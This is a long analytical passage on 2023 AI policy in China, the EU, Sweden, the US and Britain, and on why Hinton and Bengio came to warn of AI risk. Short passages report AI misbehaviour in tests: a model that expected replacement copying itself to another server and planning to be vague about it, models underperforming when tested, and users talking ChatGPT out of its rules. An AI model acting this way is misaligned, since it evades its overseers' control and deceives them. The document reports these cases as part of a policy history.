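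The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Its stated aims include promoting the healthy development of generative AI and protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Both versions are based on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

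| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Interim measures of July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be true and accurate | Must uphold the same values; providers take steps to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take steps to make it more so |
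| Security assessment and registration of algorithms | Before any service opens to the public | For services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users | Must give their real identity | Sign a service agreement when they register |
| Forbidden output | Providers retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers act promptly and report to the authorities |

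The security assessment in the draft comes from an earlier regulation on internet services that can influence public opinion. It is part of the same effort to control information, not a safety test of the kind that AI safety researchers run. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) treats information control as a central goal of all three of China's main regulations on algorithms and AI, including the April draft.

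The news about Hinton and the extinction statement both came between the April and July versions, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether the warnings influenced Chinese regulators. If they had, the July text should mention losing control of AI, or at least be stricter about powerful models. It does not mention control and is looser in almost every respect. The warnings therefore had no visible effect on these rules, though other pressures could have hidden a small one. Sheehan found that Chinese technology companies had influenced the wording of the deep synthesis rules, and they had good reason to try again.

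### The European Parliament and foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it had been under negotiation for two years when the Parliament voted on it. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants and few duties for most others. A model like GPT-4 fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. The same model can write a birthday poem or reject a job application, and its maker may not know how people are using it.

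EU governments began discussing how the Act should treat general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT's release, so The Diplomat (2023) was only partly right to report that ChatGPT caught the Act's drafters "off guard". In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, proposed a clause that would have mostly left such systems outside the law. In May 2022 France, then in the chair, proposed instead that makers of general-purpose systems should meet many of the duties for high-risk AI if customers might put the systems to high-risk uses. The governments adopted a weaker form of this on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for ChatGPT to have inspired it. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, had been asking the EU since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. So specialists, some of them worried about severe risk,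 had raised the subject well before ChatGPT's release.

The Parliament's text went further by giving separate duties to makers of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The committees on the internal market and civil liberties approved the text on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Makers of foundation models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, test their models with the help of independent experts, and register them in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

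The text required foundation models to have "corrigibility", among other qualities. In alignment research, where the term comes from, it means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. Like the clause about evading human control in Executive Order 14110, the requirement suggests that someone familiar with alignment research helped draft the text. However, that influence came from theory rather than experiments, since corrigibility was a theoretical concept long before anyone tested models for it.

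### The answer to the pause letter

On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the AI Act published a reply to the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not support a pause. They agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention, and promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. They also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit.

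Three and a half weeks later the committees voted for such rules, but work on them had begun before the pause letter became public. Two weeks before the letter, on 14 March, Euractiv, a news site that covers the EU, reported that the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were circulating draft duties for makers of general-purpose AI. When the twelve members explained what had made them reconsider, they named the arrival of powerful AI, the public's wide access to it and its rapid improvement over the past year before mentioning the pause letter.

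The Parliament would therefore almost certainly have written rules for these models without the letter. The letter could still have affected how strict the rules were, or the decision to treat foundation models separately. Finding out would require comparing the successive drafts from March to May and asking the negotiators why they made each change. The extinction statement's effect is easier to judge, because the statement came out between the committee vote and the plenary vote, and the plenary adopted the duties for foundation models essentially as the committees had written them.

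### Von der Leyen's speech

On 13 September, the EU's most senior official read the whole extinction statement to the Parliament in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), after telling it not to underestimate the "very real threats" from AI. She attributed the statement to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, and did not name Hinton or Bengio. This is much better evidence for the power of reputation than anything in the White House officials' accounts, because she offered no test result or demonstration and relied entirely on who had signed the statement.

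Von der Leyen's proposals had much less to do with extinction than her warning did. She wanted the EU to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, but the Commission had proposed it two years before the extinction statement. She also called for a global panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to advise governments on AI's risks and benefits, which did fit the warning. Finally, she announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models, an unlikely choice for someone trying to prevent human extinction.

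She also did not propose any change to the text of the Act, which the Parliament and the governments were then negotiating. Two months later, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for foundation models with self-regulation by the companies. The deal of December 2023 kept binding duties for these models, now called "general-purpose AI models", and added others, including adversarial testing, for the most capable ones. The preamble to the final law mentions losing control of a model and models that copy themselves. These passages came after the extinction statement and the speech, so the warnings may have contributed to them. But they also came after Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley summit, and nothing in the speech links it to these passages in particular.

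### Politicians and professors in the Swedish press

Sweden is a good place to look for politicians taking up the scientists' warnings, because Max Tegmark, the physicist who initiated the pause letter, is Swedish and the country's media sometimes call on him as an expert. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, of which 74 were really about AI. Three researchers divided these up and judged whether the main argument of each concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. They counted hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence as long-term risks.

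The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Among articles about risk, those on short-term risks such as bias and unreliable face recognition accounted for most of the growth, while those on long-term risk increased less. Over the whole period, 31 articles were about short-term risk and 11 about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11, people in industry wrote one, and the two groups wrote the other two together. Politicians wrote none, and most of their articles made no argument about risk. The academics who wrote about long-term risk were mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and none was a computer scientist. One mathematician wrote four of the articles.

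Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics are leading the Swedish debate, but they counted who wrote the articles and did not measure whether anyone in government followed their lead. The sample is also small, and only one person coded each article. In the table of authors, the total for politicians is 14 articles, but the rows add up to 12. These problems do little to weaken the finding that no politician in the sample wrote an opinion piece about long-term risk, although they had almost eleven months after ChatGPT's release to do so, including seven after the pause letter.

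Sweden fits the same pattern as Italy and China, although politicians can care about an issue without writing to a newspaper, and Swedish ones could leave AI law to Brussels. ChatGPT or a similar product was enough to make officials act on AI, and they acted on problems their institutions already dealt with, such as privacy in Italy and control of information in China. The European Parliament's text came closer to addressing severe risk, with some help from specialists who had been at work since 2021. Von der Leyen was the only leader in these cases who spoke of extinction, and she was quoting the scientists' statement.

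## Hinton and Bengio: what changed their minds and whom they reached

Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories of the extinction statement that von der Leyen read to the European Parliament, so a safety experiment that alarmed either of them could have influenced her indirectly. Both have described at length what changed their minds, and judging by their accounts, such an experiment probably played little part.

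### What they are known for

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The network learns by changing its weights. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that brain cells that fire together strengthen their connections, but computer networks needed a different rule, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025). Hinton helped develop one that worked, called backpropagation. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of today's AI models learn this way.

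Bengio showed in 2003 that a neural network could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word, according to a TIME profile. Developers still train large language models on that task. His group also did early work on attention, a method for picking out the relevant parts of an input, which led to the design behind ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, developed networks that recognise images. Journalists call all three men godfathers of AI, and their role in making ChatGPT possible gives laypeople a simple reason to listen to them.

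### Hinton: jokes, analogue hardware and identical copies

Hinton had always thought that a machine that could explain a joke must understand quite a lot. In April 2022 researchers at Google, where he worked, reported that their language model PaLM could explain jokes. According to The Next Web (2022), they wrote the jokes themselves so that the model could not be repeating an explanation from the internet. Hinton said in a 2026 podcast that seeing Google's chatbots explain jokes was one of two things that made him realise "how dangerous this stuff is" (excerpted in CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*).

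Hinton also realised how much better neural networks are than people at sharing what they know, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. This came out of his work at Google on saving energy. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts and a large model needs vastly more, so he was looking for ways to run neural networks on analogue hardware. Digital chips use power to make their components behave exactly alike, so that any copy of a program gives the same results on any machine. Analogue hardware can save power by exploiting the physical quirks of its own circuits, but then weights learned on one device are useless on another, and the device's knowledge is lost when it breaks. Hinton called this "mortal computation" in a December 2022 paper.

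Hinton saw from the comparison that using all that power lets digital models share what they learn. Suppose 10,000 identical copies of a model are each trained on different material. Each copy computes how its weights should change, and every copy then applies the average of these changes, so each learns from all the material. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever one of them learned.

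Until then he had believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. In May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views, as Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, reports. A large model had at most a trillion connections and the brain had 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so perhaps it had a better way of learning. (At a conference that week he said a thousand times, according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, so these were impressions and not measurements.)

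Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He had stayed for about a year after PaLM's result on jokes, so that result alone did not make him speak out.

Hinton also had to explain why more intelligent machines would be dangerous. At the conference he said that sooner or later someone would give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and that the systems would quickly discover that getting more control helps with almost any goal. The Decoder (2023) quotes him saying that he knew of no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He argued both points from general principles and did not point to any system that researchers had caught seeking control.

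### Bengio: a winter with ChatGPT

Bengio heard the arguments about AI risk long before they persuaded him. He supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was already worried and later initiated the extinction statement. Bengio "didn't really pay too much attention", he recalled in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. In 2019 he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, about the danger of machines whose goals differ from ours. He followed the reasoning but still thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that the field was doing good.

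Bengio gives his fullest account of what happened next in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him more. He realised that it more or less passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent almost a decade trying to give neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing power and data. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time left from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20.

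Bengio signed the pause letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier and that the unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his mind. At that point he was mainly worried about what people would do with AI. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and that the likely danger was people using such tools to manipulate public opinion or concentrate power. He also distanced himself from much of what others had written about long-term risks to humanity.

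By late May, Bengio was writing about losing control of AI. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he argued that human-level AI is possible because brains are machines. A computer that learned as well as a human would soon surpass humans, because it could copy itself, pool the experience of its copies and read the whole internet. Someone could give such a system goals and let it act on them. Unless those goals reliably protected people, the system might do catastrophic harm in pursuing them, and nobody knew how to ensure that protection.

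Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached the same conclusion "without talking to each other". That is probably true of their initial alarm, but their views were not fully independent, because both men were reacting to a few similar language models and Bengio later credited Hinton with explaining why digital machines would surpass humans.

### Evidence of ability and evidence of misbehaviour

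Neither Hinton nor Bengio named a safety experiment among the things that changed his mind. PaLM's joke explanations came from a designed test, but that test measured what the model could do, not whether it would cause harm. Evidence of AI misbehaviour appears mostly in Bengio's later writing, where it supports a conclusion he had already reached.

| Evidence | Who cited it | What it was evidence of | Did it come before his change of mind? |
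| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM explains new jokes | Hinton | Ability | Yes |
| Digital copies can pool what they learn | Hinton, later Bengio | Ability | Yes for Hinton |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 in ordinary use | Bengio | Ability | Yes |
| Users talk ChatGPT out of its rules against abusive answers | Bengio | Misbehaviour, found by users | Probably, but he cited it only in May |
| Auto-GPT, a program that lets a chatbot act on the internet | Bengio | Ability to act | No, it came out just after he signed the pause letter |
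| GPT-4 gets help from a hired worker | Bengio | Misbehaviour, in a designed test | OpenAI reported it two weeks before he signed, but he did not give it as a reason |
| GPT-4 gives non-experts advice on making a pandemic pathogen | Bengio | Potential for misuse, in a designed test | No, it dates from June |

Bengio cited both GPT-4 tests in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) as examples of what a criminal or an autonomous AI might do. When he explained his own change of mind there, he wrote about the progress of generative AI, which he called "the turning point".

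This is better evidence than the silence of the White House officials, because they were answering reporters' questions, while Bengio wrote thousands of words about his own reasons and an alarming experiment would have strengthened his case. In the August essay he came close to saying that no experiment could have settled the matter. He wrote that AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments before drawing conclusions, but nobody has experience of machines more intelligent than people, so researchers must reason more like social scientists.

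Bengio read more safety research in the spring and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Some of that research is experimental, and in June his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* referred readers to examples from DeepMind of how hard it is to give a system the right goal. But he had known the basic argument since 2019, from a book, and using ChatGPT shortened his timeline. He told Obsolete that once his timeline changed, it was like "one plus one equals two": nobody knows how to make such AI safe, and it might arrive in five years. So the theory of alignment probably did more to alarm him than its experiments did, although it had no visible effect on him until ChatGPT came out.

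### Whom they reached

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee with Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the chair, Richard Blumenthal, stressed his witnesses' standing. He introduced Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI" and said that listing all his awards would "probably take the rest of the afternoon". He called the panel one of the most distinguished he had seen in Congress. He said that many others had also raised the risk of human extinction, calling them "experts who know firsthand the potential for harm".

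However, Blumenthal already took the risks of AI seriously before Bengio testified. People in Connecticut had repeatedly told him that AI was "scary", and he said that the written testimony reinforced these fears. In his opening remarks, he said earlier hearings had been building agreement on ideas that included independent testing and licences for high-risk AI development. Bengio's reputation seems to have given Blumenthal authority for something he already wanted to do. Amodei also told the senators about Anthropic's tests of whether AI could help someone make biological weapons, so the hearing doesn't isolate the effect of Bengio's reputation.

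The other senators were polite about the witnesses and mostly asked about other things. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, Taiwanese chips and underpaid workers in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and phone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and how a streaming service treated female country singers. Bengio had asked for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable, for secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI, and for licences, but Congress did not pass a licensing law.

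Bengio had more lasting influence through Britain. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned him to lead an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Standing among scientists was close to being the main qualification for that job. The report let him present other people's findings to governments, including the results of safety experiments, and his reputation could help those results get governments' attention.

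Hinton's contacts are harder to document. On 2 May the Associated Press, in *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023), listed Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger among those warning about AI, but said the concerns of insiders were "attracting particular attention". Two days later Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton was getting a request to talk every two minutes. He planned to speak to Senator Bernie Sanders and the White House, who had both asked for his help. The White House asked only after Biden had seen ChatGPT and made AI a priority.

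In an interview broadcast in May 2024, Hinton told the BBC, "I was consulted by people in Downing Street." According to TechSpot, he was talking about jobs and had advised the government that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was a good idea. The government did not introduce one. This is evidence that Hinton had access to officials, but hardly that he influenced them.

In his June FAQ, Bengio wrote that media attention to existential risk was speeding up the political discussion, and he cited recent declarations by Biden and Sunak. He was well placed to notice such an effect, but the only evidence he offered was the declarations' timing, and he had an interest in believing that his own warnings mattered.

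### The argument from reputation

Senators and ministers could not check Hinton's reasoning about digital copies for themselves. If they were right to take his warning seriously anyway, the argument must go something like this:

1. Hinton and Bengio know more than almost anyone about building neural networks.
2. People who know how to build such systems are good judges of how dangerous future ones will be.
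3. Hinton and Bengio spoke against their own interest, so they probably meant what they said.
4. Therefore someone who cannot check their warning should take it seriously.

Hinton and Bengio are undisputed experts in building neural networks, but even the people who build large language models understand the training procedure much better than the model it produces. Russell told the senators that the models' inner workings "remain a mystery", and Bengio admitted in his testimony that the jump in ability had surprised him.

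The weakest step is from building AI to forecasting its risks. Bengio's FAQ contains a formula that makes the difficulty plain. He asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years we will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a medium-sized company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
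- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]. If all four probabilities are one half, the risk is about 19 per cent. If P(D), the chance that existing defences would work, is nine in ten and the others stay at one half, the risk falls below 4 per cent. A career in deep learning helps someone estimate A and, to some extent, C. It helps little with B, which depends on human malice, or D, which depends on factors such as computer security and public health. Bengio acknowledged that the poll requires expertise in several fields besides AI.

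Even on A, the two men's record as forecasters isn't impressive. A few months before he testified, Bengio thought human-level AI was at least 20 years away. He noticed the error and admitted it publicly, which arguably counts in his favour, but an estimate that has just changed by decades may well have to change again.

Hinton and Bengio were probably speaking against their own interest, at least at first. Hinton gave up a senior job at Google and said he regretted his life's work. Bengio said it was painful to suspect that his research might be destructive. At the hearing he also argued that academics in general can be trusted because many have no commercial ties and "have a reputation to keep".

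Their sacrifice was limited, though. Hinton was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving. Both men gained a much larger audience, and Bengio was asking governments to spend huge sums on the kind of research he was about to take up. Even so, the sacrifice is good evidence that they were sincere, but they could still be wrong.

So Hinton and Bengio's reputation gave officials good reason to look into the risk, but much less reason to accept any particular estimate of it. That may be why Bengio's reputation helped him get a hearing more than it helped him get his proposals into law.

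### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, but he thought they were wrong about AI risk. Towards AI's *On the Open Letter to Halt New AI Developments* noted at the time that the three men took different positions on the pause letter. Bengio signed it. Hinton did not, and he thought competition between companies and countries made stopping unrealistic. LeCun rejected the letter's premise, and in June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous".

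LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio mainly about what intelligent machines would do, not how fast AI was improving. Bengio told the Senate that all three now thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive within a few years to a couple of decades, and that he and LeCun, unlike Hinton, thought current methods lacked something needed for reasoning. LeCun argued that people want to dominate because evolution made them a social species, and that a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. He also argued that engineers would make AI safe by trial and improvement, as they had with aircraft, and wouldn't build a design that turned out to be unsafe.

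Bengio's FAQ answers both points without naming LeCun. A machine could seek survival or power without an instinct for either, he wrote, because both help achieve almost any other goal. He added that people do build unsafe things, out of greed or malice or by mistake. Whether LeCun or Bengio was right depended on whether designers could control the goals of systems more capable than any that existed. Success in training neural networks had not settled that question.

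LeCun's job as chief AI scientist at Meta is a weak reason to discount his view. Meta gave away its models, and Bengio wanted to restrict such releases, but LeCun had already made the point about dominance in *Scientific American* in 2019, well before anyone proposed licences for chatbots. The two-to-one split among the three laureates is also weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and Hinton and Bengio had influenced each other. LeCun's dissent doesn't show that the warnings were false, but it meant that a senator could not use a Turing Award to decide whom to believe about the danger.

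Officials could also hear the view of LeCun, who testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 and attended the Bletchley summit. Governments that responded to the warnings were therefore choosing between famous scientists, so something other than fame must have influenced their choice. They may have reasoned that even a disputed risk of catastrophe deserved study, or found the warnings easier to believe after using ChatGPT.

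### Whether reputation counts as an experimental result

A defender of the legitimacy claim can argue that the officials who listened to Hinton in 2023 were indirectly responding to an experiment, because his reputation came from one. For decades most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, and Hinton's arguments did not win them over. In 2012 two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify what was in a photograph. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 26 per cent for the next best entry. Hinton says in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that this "kind of opened the floodgates".

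This is partly right, but ImageNet measured how well a program recognised pictures, not whether AI was dangerous. The legitimacy claim is about safety results. If any experiment that made a scientist famous counts in its favour, then so does every statement about AI risk from a respected scientist, including LeCun's assurances that there was nothing to fear. Because nobody can repeat the 2012 ImageNet win, a claim that broad also wouldn't help a researcher decide whether to spend the next year testing models for deception.

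The story gives some support to the claim as it applies to researchers. Machine learning researchers changed their minds about neural networks when they saw a clear result on ImageNet, a test they already accepted. Hubinger and his colleagues hoped that model organisms would have the same effect. ImageNet suggests this could work, though it is easier to agree on what a photograph shows than on whether a model intends to deceive.

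### The three men in 2026

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, still warns that superintelligent AI is coming and that society is doing too little about it. By 2026 he was also using safety experiments in a way he had not in 2023. According to online notes on one of his later lectures, *Hinton*, he described a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. In the test, a model that expected to be replaced copied itself to another server and then planned to be vague about what it had done. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he said he believes AI models are already conscious. He pointed out that some of them pretend to be less capable during tests or ask whether they are being tested. Few of his colleagues accept this, and critics reply that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything. People who accept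 Hinton's view on extinction because of his reputation need a reason for not accepting his view on consciousness too.

Bengio still chairs the international report, whose second full edition came out in February 2026. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI with no goals of its own, an idea he had favoured in his 2023 essays. When he announced LawZero, he too cited experiments in which models had deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced.

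LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI models of how the physical world works. He still thought large language models would not lead to human-level AI.

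## The extinction statement and the British government

The warning that von der Leyen read to the European Parliament is a single sentence written by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The center published it on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of more than 350 people, led by Hinton and Bengio. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, read out the same sentence that October in his speech announcing the AI Safety Institute. If a warning backed only by its signatories' reputations moved any government in 2023, it was probably the British one.

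### One sentence and a list of names

The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The one-sentence statement cites no evidence, and it does not explain how AI might kill everyone or propose a way to prevent it.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is more than twice as long as the statement itself. In the preamble, the organisers explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to remove that obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously.

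Something is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In a group of 300 professors, 100 might privately think that AI could cause human extinction. If each of the 100 assumes that hardly anyone agrees and stays quiet for fear of ridicule, their silence reinforces the others' mistake. An anonymous survey would show them how many people agree. A public list of names would do more, because each of them would know that the others had seen it too, and could point to it when somebody laughed.

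The organisers thought AI research was in roughly this condition. David Krueger, who had helped push for the statement, said people used to mock his concerns (Cheddar, *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He described signing as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

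This aim also explains why the statement is so short. Hendrycks wanted to unite people who disagreed about what might go wrong and what to do about it, and he thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message. Sam Altman, who had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, could sign a sentence that didn't ask him to pause anything. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) counts this against the statement, because company chiefs could advertise the power of their technology without limiting what they did next. The statement also gave ministers who agreed with it no guidance on what to do.

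The organisers put the scientists first. On the statement's web page Hinton's name comes at the top and Bengio's second, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Each signatory has a label. Hassabis and Amodei are "AI Scientists" even though they run companies, while Altman is among the "Other Notable Figures" with Bill Gates. (The Center has probably edited the list since, as it now describes two signatories as co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which did not launch publicly until July 2023. The order may therefore have changed.)

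The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn", and its first sentence named the two Turing Award winners before the executives. It described signatories by their credentials, such as having written the standard textbooks or being the two most cited computer scientists in the world. It cited no experiment, and its only research finding came from a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Hendrycks otherwise relied on comparisons with the atomic bomb and COVID-19.

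Critics objected more to the statement's subject than to its signatories' credentials. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer feared a moral panic. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, one of the less expected signatories, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier and hoped for better this time. Those warnings also came from distinguished scientists, which is a reason for caution about how much scientists' standing moves policymakers.

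### The first official reactions

Within hours, Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." He told broadcasters the same day that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. To show that the government was already at work, he mentioned his meeting with the heads of AI companies the week before. He announced nothing new, and a day later Hayward's (2023) *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* still described the British approach as "light touch".

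The White House's response was vaguer. On 30 May a reporter asked whether Biden agreed with the statement. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, replied that AI was very powerful and that the administration was working to reduce its risks. She then referred to a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs", according to The American Presidency Project's transcript. Musk had not signed the statement, so she had apparently confused it with the pause letter, which he had signed in March. The next day a reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council whether the council took the warning seriously. "Yes, we're taking this extremely seriously," he said, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He cited as evidence the meeting with company chiefs on 4 May, almost four weeks before the statement.

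On 1 June, Biden said at a graduation ceremony that he had met "eight leading scientists" in the Oval Office and that some were very worried AI could overtake human thinking and planning, the Washington Examiner (2023) reported. He did not name them. This is better evidence than anything in his aides' interviews that he had heard scientists' fears of losing control of AI. However, he credited a conversation, which is very unlikely to have been arranged in response to the extinction statement, published only two days earlier.

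The statement's organisers saw a larger change in Washington. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* said that Jean-Pierre had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier. The Independent had reported that she and several other people in the room chuckled at one after the pause letter. The newsletter contrasted her laughter with a new national research plan that called for more work on existential risk.

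The research plan mentions existential risk, but it came out a week before the statement. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates such research, dates the plan to 23 May in its listing, *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). A plan that many agencies have to agree on also takes much longer than a week to write, and parts of the text date from the 2016 and 2019 versions.

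The safety chapter of the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) mentions "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" in one sentence. The next sentence adds other long-term risks, including specification gaming, in which a system meets the numerical targets people set for it without doing the task they wanted. Like the clause about evading human control in Executive Order 14110, this suggests that someone familiar with alignment research helped draft the document. The extinction statement may have made it easier for officials to talk about extinction in public, but at least one official had written about existential risk before the statement appeared.

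Jen Easterly, the head of the US cybersecurity agency, had already compared AI with nuclear weapons in April, before the extinction statement, and called AI the biggest issue of the century, according to MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction*.

### From a light touch to Bletchley Park

Sunak's government had shown little sign of alarm about AI at the start of spring. On 29 March it published a white paper titled "AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach". It proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new one, consider principles such as safety, transparency and fairness in their own sectors. The pause letter became public the same day, too late to affect the white paper.

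In April the government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, modelling it on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. A month later, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) listed the taskforce's first aim as using AI to improve public services and people's lives, followed by advancing AI safety. The taskforce therefore had the money to become a laboratory for testing dangerous models, but it was not yet one.

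On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The official account, published that day, describes the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The account is otherwise much like the white paper, which it praises, but this phrase shows that the prime minister was discussing existential risk six days before the extinction statement came out.

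TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives details that the official account left out. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to discuss the risks. He invited them to a summit on AI safety and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release.

The government announced the summit on 7 June, while Sunak was on his way to see Biden. At the White House, Sunak said he and Biden had agreed to work together on AI safety. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers to people's values and freedoms and about "the most extreme risks of all". He then announced that the companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models.

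Sunak was more careful when asked directly whether he believed in an existential risk, and attributed that belief to others without adopting it himself. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he talked about jobs and misuse, and then about models with abilities their makers had not foreseen. He said this led people to talk about very significant risks "that some would call existential".

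TIME reports that Downing Street had negotiated the wording of the promise of access with the companies, but not what it meant. British officials asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The officials then found that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately admitted that they should not have asked for the weights. They still worried that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs.

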